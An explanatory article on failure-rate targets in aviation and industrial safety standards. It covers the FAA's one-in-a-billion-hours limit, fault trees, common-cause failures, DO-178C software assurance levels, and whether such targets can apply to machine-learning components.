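# Failure-rate targets in aviation, automotive and industrial safety standards, and whether they can apply to machine learning

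## What a failure-rate target is

A failure-rate target is an upper limit on how often a system may fail in a dangerous way. Regulators and standards bodies set such limits for equipment on which lives depend, such as aircraft flight controls, the emergency shutdown systems of chemical plants, and the steering and braking electronics of cars. The limit for the worst failures of an airliner's systems is about one per billion flight hours. Two international standards, IEC 61508 for industrial safety electronics and ISO 26262 for road vehicles, contain comparable figures. Engineers developed the arithmetic for hardware that wears out and breaks. Aircraft and car makers are now working with machine-learning components, whose behaviour is derived from data, and it is not obvious that the same arithmetic applies to them.

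### Hours, demands and miles

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, usually per hour of operation. An hourly rate suits a function that works continuously, such as the electronics that keep an aircraft stable. It suits a protective function less well, because such a function is idle most of the time. For example, a valve that shuts a gas pipe when the pressure climbs too high may go years without being needed. For protective functions like this, engineers use the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function does not work when it is needed. *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses a PFD for functions needed less than about once a year and an hourly rate for the rest.

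The two measures are related by multiplication. In an example from *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a dangerous situation arises once a year and the protective function has a PFD of 5 × 10⁻³, or one in 200. The situation therefore goes unchecked about once every 200 years.

Road accident figures introduce a third unit, since the people who compile them usually count accidents per mile driven. Converting a rate per mile to a rate per hour requires an average speed. One failure per million miles is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for a fleet that averages 30 miles an hour and 6 × 10⁻⁵ for a fleet that averages 60, so a comparison between a car and an aircraft depends partly on the car's average speed.

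Most calculations assume that the failure rate, written λ (lambda), does not change with time. The probability that a device has failed by time t is then

P(t) = 1 − exp(−λt).

When λt is small, the probability of failure is very nearly λt, so engineers multiply the rate by the time. With a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and 500 hours of use, the product is 0.05 and the exact probability is 0.0488. At the much lower rates in safety standards, the difference is too small to matter.

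The same shortcut gives the PFD of a device that can fail without anyone noticing. If technicians test it every τ hours, the probability that it has already failed rises from zero just after one test to about λτ just before the next, and averages about λτ/2. For a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test (8,760 hours), the PFD is about 0.0044. Testing twice as often halves the PFD without changing the hardware, so any claim about a PFD depends on the operator's maintenance schedule.

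A constant rate means that a device's age does not affect its chance of failing in the next hour. Lundteigen notes that this would be a poor model of human beings. It is a fair model of electronics in the middle of their life, after the units with manufacturing defects have failed and before wear sets in. Over a lifetime, the failure rate starts high, flattens out and rises again (engineers call this shape a bathtub curve), and the constant λ describes the flat stretch. A very small rate describes a population of devices. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a million devices in the flat part of the curve would produce one failure every thousand hours on average. The same rate corresponds to a mean time to failure of a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years, though nobody believes that a circuit board would last that long.

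Electronics makers measure rates of this size in FIT, short for "failures in time". One FIT is one failure per billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

### Severity and budgets

The permitted probability falls as the harm grows. Risk analysts commonly treat the risk of an event as its frequency combined with its consequences, so an event that kills two hundred people has to be far rarer than one that injures a single person for the two risks to be comparable. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on how to show that an airliner's systems are safe, applies this idea to "failure conditions", which are effects on the aircraft and its occupants caused by one or more failures. A minor failure condition, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, may happen once or more in the life of each airplane. A catastrophic one, with multiple deaths and usually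 the loss of the aircraft, has to be so improbable that nobody expects it to happen even once in the operating life of all airplanes of the type.

The limit therefore applies to a dangerous outcome of a function, not to a piece of equipment. Likewise, Lundteigen points out that the grades of dependability in IEC 61508 apply to a particular safety function, never to the safety system as a whole. A valve that sticks open, for example, is dangerous where safety requires closing it but harmless where safety requires opening it. So although the valve has a failure rate on its own, a target can be set for it only after someone has traced what its failure does in the system.

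Analysts usually do this tracing with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the dangerous outcome and works down to the part failures that could produce it. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016) contains a small example in which the dangerous outcome is a warning lamp circuit that fails to light. A resistor can break the circuit, a capacitor can short it, or both lamps can burn out. The analyst adds the probabilities of events when any one of them is enough (a close approximation when the probabilities are small), and multiplies them when the events have to occur together. Over a service life of 9,500 hours, the circuit's failure rate comes to 5.061 FIT, which is a probability of about one in 21,000 that the indication is missing at some point in that life. A designer can also run the same arithmetic backwards, starting from a limit on missing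 indications and working out each part's budget, the share of that limit it may use up.

An industrial example from Lundteigen shows how unevenly a budget can be split among components. A protective function has three sensors, two of which must work, a single controller, and two valves, one of which must work. Technicians test everything once a year. The sensors contribute 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ to the PFD, the valves 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ and the controller 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, for a total of about 7.4 × 10⁻⁴. The controller fails ten times less often than a sensor and thirty times less often than a valve, yet it contributes more than half the total because it has no backup.

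The budget can also account for how long a failure stays hidden. A latent failure, usually a dead backup, goes unnoticed until a check or a second failure reveals it. In the FAA's illustration, the probability that a hidden failure is already present is one in a thousand and the remaining part fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour, which gives a combined rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the remaining part instead fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, a designer can reach the same combined rate by cutting the probability of the hidden failure to one in ten thousand, for instance through more frequent checks.

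### Random and systematic failures

All of this arithmetic takes part failures as its input, and it works best for random hardware failures, which are physical failures whose timing a measured rate can describe. For example, nobody can predict the month in which corrosion will make a particular valve stick, but the records of a few thousand valves yield a usable rate.

A systematic failure comes from a flaw in requirements, design or code, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. Lundteigen's example is a smoke detector installed in the wrong place. The detector isn't broken, but it may never detect smoke, and replacing it with a new one in the same place would not help. The only fix is to change the installation. Software failures are systematic because code does not wear out. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques* holds that probabilistic methods cannot model the systematic failures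 of deterministic software, but whether such failures can have a probability is disputed.

Field data mix the two kinds of failure. Lundteigen explains that manufacturers leave systematic faults out of their published rates because they cannot know how a customer will install and use the product, yet failures in operation often have systematic causes. Technicians do not always have time to find the cause, and a fault repaired without understanding it may come back. She advises counting systematic failures in the statistics unless someone has completely removed their cause. A rate from a manufacturer's certificate and a rate from operating records can therefore measure different things even when they share a name and unit, and the certificate's rate will usually be lower.

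### Redundancy and shared causes

Single components seldom achieve a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* estimates a rate of 28 FIT (failures per billion hours) for the chip that drives the motor in a car's power steering. If every failure of that chip were dangerous, its rate would be 28 times such a limit. Designers reach very low failure rates by duplicating components. If two channels can each do the job alone, and each fails with probability 10⁻⁵ during a flight, the probability that both fail on the same flight is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, provided the failures are independent.

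Suppose that one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both channels. The probability of a shared failure is then 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷, a thousand times the failure probability in the first calculation. Independent failures still contribute about 10⁻¹⁰, which is negligible by comparison. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause disables several supposedly independent channels. Lundteigen describes two shutdown valves that both fail to close because they have the same type of undersized actuator. Two pressure sensors can also both give wrong readings because technicians calibrated them by the same faulty procedure.

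The usual way to put this into a calculation is the beta-factor model, which splits a channel's failure rate λ into a shared part βλ and an independent part (1 − β)λ. For failures that stay hidden between tests, β typically lies between 1% and 10%. Lundteigen computes the PFD for arrangements in which any one channel is enough, with a hidden failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test:

| Channels | PFD if all failures are independent | PFD if 5% of failures are shared |
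|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.38 × 10⁻³ | 4.38 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 2.56 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.42 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 1.68 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.19 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 1.18 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.19 × 10⁻⁴ |

In the middle column, each extra channel makes failure more than a hundred times rarer. In the right-hand column, the second channel helps a good deal, but the third and fourth hardly help at all. With β at 5%, adding channels can't lower the figure below about a twentieth of its single-channel value.

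The model can be too harsh because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel, when a given cause might spare one of four. A Norwegian refinement, the PDS method, multiplies the shared part by 0.3 for four channels. This lowers the last entry to about 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is still more than fifty thousand times the figure for independent failures.

The value of β thus largely determines the result, and it is among the least certain numbers in the calculation. Shared failures are rare, so there is little data on them. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) provides beta-factors and checklists for particular types of equipment, based on operational experience. For a device with no operating history, Lundteigen describes a machinery checklist in which the analyst gives points for measures such as separate cable routes, different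 technologies in the two channels and staff who understand common-cause failures. A score of 77 out of 100 gives a β of 2%, and a score of 35 or less gives 10%. In her three-sensor example, β values of 5% for the sensors and 10% for the valves roughly triple the total PFD, from about 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.2 × 10⁻³. Shared failures of the two valves make up more than half of the new total.

Analysts can also misjudge earlier, when they draw the fault tree. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques* cites evidence that analysts tend to believe that events they have drawn as separate boxes are independent, even where observation would show a correlation. To guard against this, the FAA counts failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and it allows no single failure to lead to a catastrophe, however small its calculated probability.

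Redundancy protects least against systematic failures. Two channels that run the same program on the same input share every flaw in that program, so the fraction of these failures that affects both channels may be close to one.

### Components that learn from data

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data by machine learning, together with its pre- and post-processing. In a camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway, for example, the learned component includes the step that crops and rescales the image, the neural network that marks the corners of the runway, and the code that turns those corners into a position. A learned component does not wear out. Its wrong answers result from how training shaped it, so they are much more like the fault in the misplaced smoke detector than the one in the corroded valve.

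How often a learned component gives a wrong answer depends on how often each kind of input occurs in use (its input distribution), so an error rate means little unless that distribution is specified. If the runway network fails on one night image in a thousand and one daytime image in a hundred thousand, an airline that makes a tenth of its landings at night would see an average error of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per image. An airline that makes half of its landings at night would see about 5 × 10⁻⁴ with the same software.

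The operational design domain is the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work. For the runway system, it might cover paved runways, a minimum visibility and a range of approach angles. A developer can avoid making any claim about fog by leaving it out of the domain, provided that the aircraft or its crew can tell when fog is present. The domain lists which conditions may occur but doesn't specify how common each one is, so two fleets can both stay inside it and have different input distributions.

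For any target, whether it applies to a relay or a neural network, one can ask who set it, how a design meets it on paper, and what evidence could show that the equipment meets it in use. A design meets the target on paper when a calculation like the ones above gives a result below the limit, but this does not guarantee that the equipment will meet it in use. The FAA cautions that component failure data are typically too imprecise for accurate estimates, so the numbers supplement engineering judgment rather than replace it. Evidence from use comes from counting failures over hours, demands or miles of operation, and a lower limit requires more operation.

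## One in a billion flight hours: the target for aircraft systems

The limit of one catastrophe per billion flight hours goes back to the 1960s and the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The FAA gives the derivation in an appendix to its 2024 circular (a circular is the agency's published guidance on how to comply with a regulation). The British Civil Aviation Authority put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. It roughly estimated that 10% of these accidents resulted from the design of the airplane's systems. Severe accidents from all the systems of a new design together should therefore be rarer than

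10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

A limit on the total is hard to work with. According to *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an edition of the European authorities' guidance, nobody can say whether an airplane meets it until someone has analysed all its systems together. The British authority found the same when it certified Concorde. It therefore assumed that an airliner has no more than one hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

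10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

With this figure, an engineer can check one failure condition without knowing anything about the other ninety-nine.

### How rough the inputs were

All three inputs are round numbers, and other accounts give different figures. An article in the trade magazine Vertical puts the worldwide accident rate in the 1970s at roughly four per million hours. A tenth of that is four system-caused accidents per ten million hours, and the article explains the limit of one per ten million as a deliberate improvement. In the FAA's account, the same limit holds new airplanes to the existing rate. Both accounts arrive at 10⁻⁷, but their starting rates differ by a factor of four.

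The count of one hundred has even less support, as *AMJ25.1309 Change15* says it was assumed "arbitrarily". If an airliner had three hundred catastrophic failure conditions, the same reasoning would give each a limit of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. If the count stayed at one hundred but systems caused a fifth of accidents instead of a tenth, the limit would be 2 × 10⁻⁹.

The equal split is also a convenience. Suppose one failure condition has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour and the other ninety-nine have 10⁻¹⁰ each. The total is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, a seventh of what the British authority allowed for the whole airplane, even though one condition has five times its share. So 10⁻⁹ is best understood as a reasonable order of magnitude for dividing up a total.

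### From Concorde to the 2024 rule

Older airworthiness rules mostly specified what designers had to build. An article in Vertical quotes one that required guards on chain sprockets to keep the chain from jamming. Such rules worked while each system was simple and largely separate from the others. According to the article, they stopped being enough in the early 1960s, because automatic landing systems had many connections to other equipment and nobody could tell by inspection whether they were safe. Regulators began to specify the level of safety they expected and left designers to show that their systems reached it.

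American regulators had long used a "single fault" test, which considered what would happen if any one thing failed. In 1970 they revised the rule, section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness standards, to cover multiple faults as well. The rule used terms such as "extremely improbable", and the FAA gave them numbers in a 1982 circular, *System Design Analysis*. The circular sorted functions into non-essential, essential and critical. A failure condition affecting an essential function had to have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ or less, and one that would prevent safe flight and landing had to be at 10⁻⁹ or less. The FAA called these figures goals and said that the ranges overlapped because probability estimates are inexact.

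This left a gap of four orders of magnitude between the limits for the two upper classes. It also put a failure that injured a few passengers in the same class as one that moderately increased the pilots' workload. In its 1988 revision, the FAA told manufacturers to agree on a probability with the certification office for each case, with lower probabilities for worse effects. The European authorities had kept the British scheme, which filled the gap with a separate "hazardous" class.

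The FAA did not adopt that class until *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that also added limits on hidden failures. An advisory group had recommended consistent criteria for these failures in 2010, and the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, had put them into its own standards in January 2020. The 10⁻⁹ figure has not changed since Concorde. Vertical reports that EASA plans to extend it to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, although the estimates behind it describe large airliners.

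### The severity classes

The 2024 circular has five classes. The probabilities are averages per flight hour, and each applies to one failure condition.

| Class | Typical effects | Allowed frequency in words | Allowed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins; some physical discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ or less |
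| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins; physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on; serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

From minor upwards, the limit for each class is a hundred times stricter than the one before. The 10⁻³ for minor conditions is only for reference, since manufacturers do not have to calculate how likely those conditions are.

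Every value in the last column is approximate ("on the order of"). Because part failure data are imprecise, the FAA accepts a calculated result up to twice the figure for a major condition and up to three times the figure for a hazardous or catastrophic one. A calculated rate of 3 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour can therefore meet the catastrophic target, and the agency may accept higher rates in particular cases.

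The regulation requires catastrophic failure conditions to be extremely improbable, and the FAA offers 10⁻⁹ as a guideline for judging this when a manufacturer chooses to calculate the probability. For a very simple and conventional installation, the agency may accept engineering judgment without a calculation. The 1982 circular gave the example that two reliable and independent systems, each with its own internal duplicate, would not normally be expected to fail together.

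### The separate rule on single failures

Section 25.1309 separately prohibits any single failure from causing a catastrophe, so a part that could bring down the airplane by itself is not allowed, even if its calculated failure rate is 10⁻¹² per hour. Designers have to assume that any one element may fail on any flight.

The Concorde standard set probabilities for the less severe classes but none for individual catastrophic conditions, because the British authority did not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure. The authority introduced the 10⁻⁹ figure later and applied it only to catastrophes that need more than one failure.

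Keeping the two requirements separate limits the harm from a wrong estimate. Suppose an analyst believes that two independent channels each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ on a flight, but one is actually a thousand times more likely to fail. The probability of losing both is then 10⁻⁷ rather than 10⁻¹⁰, but the second channel still saves almost every flight on which the first one fails. If the analyst instead believes that a single part fails with probability 10⁻¹⁰ and has overlooked a form of corrosion, there is no backup to prevent an accident when the corroded part fails.

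The FAA allows a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable and experienced person would agree will not happen. The manufacturer may not use probabilities to justify this exception. In the 1988 revision, the FAA added that even extensive experience without the failure "can never be enough" on its own.

Fire protection in the cargo hold shows how the FAA keeps a probability calculation from justifying a poor design. Such a system matters only if there is a fire, and the FAA lists cargo fires at about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. To keep unprotected fires below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the system would need to work only about 97% of the time, since

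3.5 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.0286 ≈ 10⁻⁹.

By this calculation, an airline could fly with failed fire protection on one flight in 35. The FAA instead expects any single failure that disables the protection to meet the criteria for a major failure condition.

### From a list of functions to a probability

A safety assessment begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the functions of the airplane and its systems, work out what would happen if each were lost or malfunctioned, and assign each effect a severity class. They can do this before anyone has chosen the hardware, because the effect of losing a function depends on what it does for the airplane. Vertical's examples of catastrophic conditions include an unrecoverable loss of control and the loss of all cockpit displays when the pilots cannot see outside.

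The class of a failure condition determines how much work its assessment requires. For a major failure condition, a good service record on similar airplanes is often enough. For a hazardous or catastrophic one, the FAA usually expects a detailed analysis, commonly using a fault tree. The analyst uses the tree to find the minimal cut sets, which are combinations of part failures that produce the failure condition only if every failure in the combination occurs. The probability of the failure condition is approximately the sum of the cut sets' probabilities.

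The limit is an average over the airplane's life, so the analyst next has to convert the result. The procedure takes a flight of average length, works out the probability of the failure condition on each flight, and averages over flights:

average probability per flight hour = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) ÷ (n × T),

where Pₖ is the probability that the failure condition occurs on flight k, n is the number of flights and T is the average flight time in hours. The flights can have different probabilities because a hidden failure becomes more likely to be present as the time since the last check grows.

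Dividing by flight time can give odd results when the danger is confined to one part of the flight. *Normalized Average Probability*, a page on the unsigned mathematics site MathPages, gives the example of a system that is dangerous only in the first half hour, when its failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The probability is then 10⁻⁸ per flight. Although takeoff is equally dangerous in both, an airplane that averages ten hours per flight exactly meets the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, while one that averages two hours exceeds it, at 5 × 10⁻⁹.

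The 2024 circular requires manufacturers to divide the probability per flight by one hour, whatever the flight's actual length, when a failure condition can arise only in a particular phase of flight. Both airplanes in the example then have a figure of 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit.

Some of the inputs are events outside the airplane's systems, such as ice or a strong crosswind, and the FAA publishes probabilities that manufacturers may use for them. A few have changed greatly as data improved. For a flight condition that calls for a stall warning, the agency lists an older value of 10⁻² per flight and a newer one of 4 × 10⁻⁶, from a 2017 Dutch study. An analysis that multiplies a part's failure probability by the newer value could give a result 2,500 times lower for the same part.

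The calculation includes no probabilities for some other important causes of accidents. The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify flight crew errors. An analyst may assume that pilots respond correctly if a warning is recognisable and the required response does not overload them. This is a strong assumption, and after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 telling the agency to emphasise clear documentation of pilot response times. The calculation also excludes mistakes in requirements, design or code. To control these, the FAA relies on development assurance, a graded system of engineering discipline.

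### Hidden failures and the new limits

An average over all flights can conceal a few very dangerous ones. For example, a catastrophe might require two failures, one of which stays hidden until the next check. On most flights the backup works, but on a few it has already failed before takeoff, and one more failure would destroy the airplane. According to the FAA, American rules did not prevent the certification of such designs until 2024, and weak standards for hidden failures had contributed to accidents and incidents.

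The new rule first requires the manufacturer to eliminate significant hidden failures as far as practical, for example with a monitor that alerts the crew. Checks by mechanics at long intervals are a poor substitute. Where a catastrophe could still result from two failures, either of which might stay hidden for more than one flight, two numerical limits apply in addition to 10⁻⁹:

- The probability that the hidden failure is present must be no more than 1/1000. If several hidden failures could each combine with the same second failure, the limit applies to their sum.
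- With the hidden failure assumed to be present, the remaining failures that could complete the catastrophe must total no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

The FAA illustrates these limits with a fault tree for 2.5-hour flights. The tree has seven cut sets, and their probabilities follow from the failure rates and exposure times. In this table, an active failure is one that occurs during the flight.

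| Cut set | Active failure, per flight | Other failure or failures | Product, per flight | Under the new limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Hidden, 4 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Fails: hidden failure too likely |
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Hidden, 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fails: remaining failure too frequent |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Same hidden failure as in 2 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fails when added to 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Hidden, 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Passes |
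| 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Active, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Not applicable: nothing hidden |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | Hidden, 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | Passes |
| 7 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Two hidden, 4 × 10⁻³ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Not applicable: three failures |

In the first cut set, the active part fails at 10⁻⁷ per hour, so its probability of failing during a 2.5-hour flight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The hidden part fails at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so the probability that it has failed by the end of that interval is 4 × 10⁻³. Using this figure is cautious, since the average over the interval is half as large. The product of the two probabilities is 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is below the limit. The design still does not comply, because the hidden part's failure probability is four times the permitted 1/1000. Checking the part every 250 hours would reduce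 that probability to 1/1000.

More frequent checks would not make the second cut set comply. Its hidden failure is already rare, at 10⁻⁵, but once it is present, the airplane depends on a part that fails at 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is twice the limit on the remaining risk and twenty thousand times the 10⁻⁹ allowed on average. The part in the third cut set adds another 10⁻⁵ per hour, since it combines with the same hidden failure. To comply, the manufacturer would need more reliable parts, another layer of backup, or a monitor that reveals the hidden failure at once.

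The seven products add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, so the complete fault tree meets the one-in-a-billion target. The FAA would still reject the design for two reasons.

### What a whole fleet would experience

Five thousand airplanes that each fly 60,000 hours accumulate 3 × 10⁸ flight hours. If one catastrophic failure condition is exactly at the limit, the expected number of occurrences over the life of that fleet is

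3 × 10⁸ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.3.

The chance of at least one occurrence is about 26%, which only loosely fits the requirement that the failure condition not be expected to occur even once in that time. For a hundred such conditions, the expected number of catastrophes is 30.

The expected losses were lower at the scale the target's originators had in mind. MathPages describes the original aim as a chance below 1 in 100 that a given system causes a catastrophe in ten million flight hours. A hundred systems at that limit would cause one loss, on average, in those ten million hours. The fleet in the example flies thirty times as many hours, so it would have thirty losses.

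No regulator would regard thirty losses from system failures as a success, and the FAA states that its probabilities are not accident-rate goals or expectations. Thirty is also a poor forecast. It may be too high, because many failure conditions have calculated probabilities well below the limit, analysts often use cautious inputs, and Vertical suggests that only a few aircraft-level conditions are truly catastrophic. It could just as easily be too low, because a fault tree can miss a shared cause and assigns no probability to a pilot's mistake or a design flaw. The 10⁻⁹ limit is a test for one part of the analysis and is only indirectly related to the number of crashes.

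### The accident record as evidence

The FAA argues that the values should stay as they are because airplanes designed this way have continued to be acceptably safe in service. It credits the combination of fail-safe design, engineering judgment and calculation. This is a reasonable argument for the whole process, but it gives little support to the number itself, because nobody has operated a comparable fleet certified to 10⁻⁸ or without a numerical target.

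The process has also failed at times. In its 2024 rule, the FAA responds to several recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. One, made after the crash of USAir Flight 427 in 1994, called for reliably redundant rudder controls. Another followed the loss of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in 2000 and asked the FAA to ensure, where possible, that failures caused by wear would not be catastrophic. A third came after battery failures on the Boeing 787 and concerned how assumptions and data are justified in safety assessments of new technology. The remedy in each case was a better design rule or a better-supported analysis, and none required a target below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

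Counting accidents could in principle test the total of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems. At that rate, a fleet with 3 × 10⁸ flight hours would be expected to have thirty catastrophes caused by systems, so an aircraft type with two or three would clearly be doing better. But it is hard to decide which accidents to count. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which covers worldwide operations from 1959 to 2025, uses standard occurrence categories, but an accident that begins with a broken sensor and ends with the pilots losing control could reasonably count as a system failure or as a loss of control. The original estimate that systems cause 10% of accidents depended on the same kind of judgment.

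For a single failure condition the record is much weaker evidence. These are the chances that the same fleet would go through its entire life without one occurrence:

| True rate per flight hour | Expected occurrences in 3 × 10⁸ hours | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.3 | 74% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.9 | 41% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3 | 5% |

A failure-free record over the life of a very successful airliner would rule out a rate ten times the limit with some confidence, but not one three times the limit. By then the airplanes would also be near retirement. Manufacturers also usually change the design after a serious incident, so the hours flown before the change are evidence about a different design.

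If a failure condition had a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the chance of seeing it in a new aircraft type's first ten million hours would be about 1%. If it does happen that early, the analysis was most likely wrong, perhaps because it treated two dependent failures as independent. The FAA therefore holds that a calculation meeting the 10⁻⁹ target is not enough if relevant experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

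Vertical argues that regulators make too little use of this kind of evidence. A safety assessment may be reopened after an accident, but the article finds no systematic process for checking the assessment's assumptions over the whole operating life of an aircraft type. The FAA does allow some learning in service for novel systems that lack adequate data. The manufacturer builds extra caution into the design or analysis, for instance by scheduling checks more often than the best estimate would require, and may lengthen the intervals once data from the fleet fill the gap.

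## Aircraft software is graded by rigour, not by failure rate

The calculation of how likely an airliner's systems are to fail leaves out software mistakes. To limit those mistakes, regulators specify how thoroughly a manufacturer must develop and check the software, and require more checks where a failure would do more harm.

The FAA justifies this approach by the limits of testing. Engineers could once find the design errors in a simple system by testing it exhaustively. But a system with 40 on/off inputs has 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion, and testing a thousand per second would take 35 years. Software that remembers earlier inputs has far more states. For complex systems, the FAA therefore accepts development assurance, a planned set of activities meant to give adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and code.

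### From severity to objectives

ARP4754B, from the standards body SAE International, is the industry's guideline for developing aircraft and their systems. LDRA's *DO 178C Technical Briefing v2.1*, a guide from a maker of software-testing tools, outlines the process. Engineers first work out how a system could contribute to each failure condition. The severity of those conditions determines the system's development assurance level (DAL), from A for catastrophic to E for no safety effect. The engineers then allocate levels to the software and electronic hardware inside the system. An allocated level can be lower if independent parts would both have to go wrong to cause the failure condition. For instance, two independent channels at level B can sometimes serve a function whose loss would be catastrophic.

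A second document, DO-178C, lists objectives for each software level. RTCA, an American aviation standards organisation, completed it in 2011. Regulators accept it as a way to comply with their rules, though it isn't law. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, a manufacturer that uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the level assigned to its software.

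An objective is something the developer has to show, for example that the source code complies with the requirements. Some objectives have to be met "with independence", which, as Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains, means that someone other than the author of an item verifies it. Rapita Systems, another maker of testing tools, gives these counts:

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
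|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

Other published counts of the independent objectives are three lower at each level from A to D. Holloway and Graydon (2018) went through DO-178C level by level in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, and their findings support the table's differences between levels. They find that level B adds seven objectives to level C: three on compatibility with the computer that will run the software, three on verifiability and one on test coverage. They also list thirteen objectives for which level B adds a requirement for independence, which matches the difference between the table's counts of 21 for level B and 8 for level C.

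Six of those thirteen objectives concern the requirements and the code that implements them. An independent person has to confirm that the software's high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, that the more detailed low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, and that the source code and the finished program comply with the low-level ones. The high-level and low-level requirements also have to be accurate and consistent. The other seven cover the accuracy of the algorithms, the data files that configure the program, and the coverage of the tests.

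The largest step is from D to C. At level D, the developer must show that the finished program satisfies its high-level requirements. Level C adds checks on the low-level requirements, the software's architecture and the source code, and also requires the developer to start measuring how much of the code the tests exercise.

### What the tests have to cover

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Developers write the tests from the requirements, run them, and look for code that no test has reached.

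Suppose that software extends the panels that help to slow an airplane after landing if the pilot has armed them (A) and either the left wheels (B) or the right wheels (C) are turning. In code, the decision is "if A and (B or C)", followed by a statement that extends the panels. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, of which these four matter here:

| Test | A | B | C | Panels extend? |
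|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Statement coverage, which applies from level C upwards, requires the tests to execute every statement at least once. Test 1 is enough for this code. Decision coverage, which applies at levels B and A, requires each decision to come out true at least once and false at least once, so the developer needs tests 1 and 2.

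Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. The four tests achieve MC/DC without trying all eight combinations.

The extra tests can expose mistakes. If the programmer had typed "not C" instead of "C", the software would still pass tests 1 and 2, which are enough for decision coverage. But it would fail test 3, because the panels would extend with no wheels turning.

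None of this helps if the requirement itself is incomplete. Perhaps the panels should also stay in unless the engines are at idle, but nobody wrote that down. The code then has no engine condition to cover, and the developer has no requirement that calls for testing one, so the software still passes all four tests with full MC/DC.

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) suggests three possible purposes for MC/DC. First, the criterion makes testing thorough. Second, it forces developers to write very detailed requirements, since tests based on vague ones would not reach every branch of the code. Third, it reveals code that no requirement calls for, which might run unexpectedly in flight. If a developer proposes a substitute for MC/DC, perhaps because the criterion means little for a neural network, the substitute might serve only the first purpose.

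### Why the fault tree leaves software errors out

The objectives contain no failure rate. Pai (2025) writes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probability and concentrate on finding and correcting development errors. Numerical targets pass down from the aircraft to its systems and then to the hardware, but not to the software. Engineers verify the targets at the hardware level.

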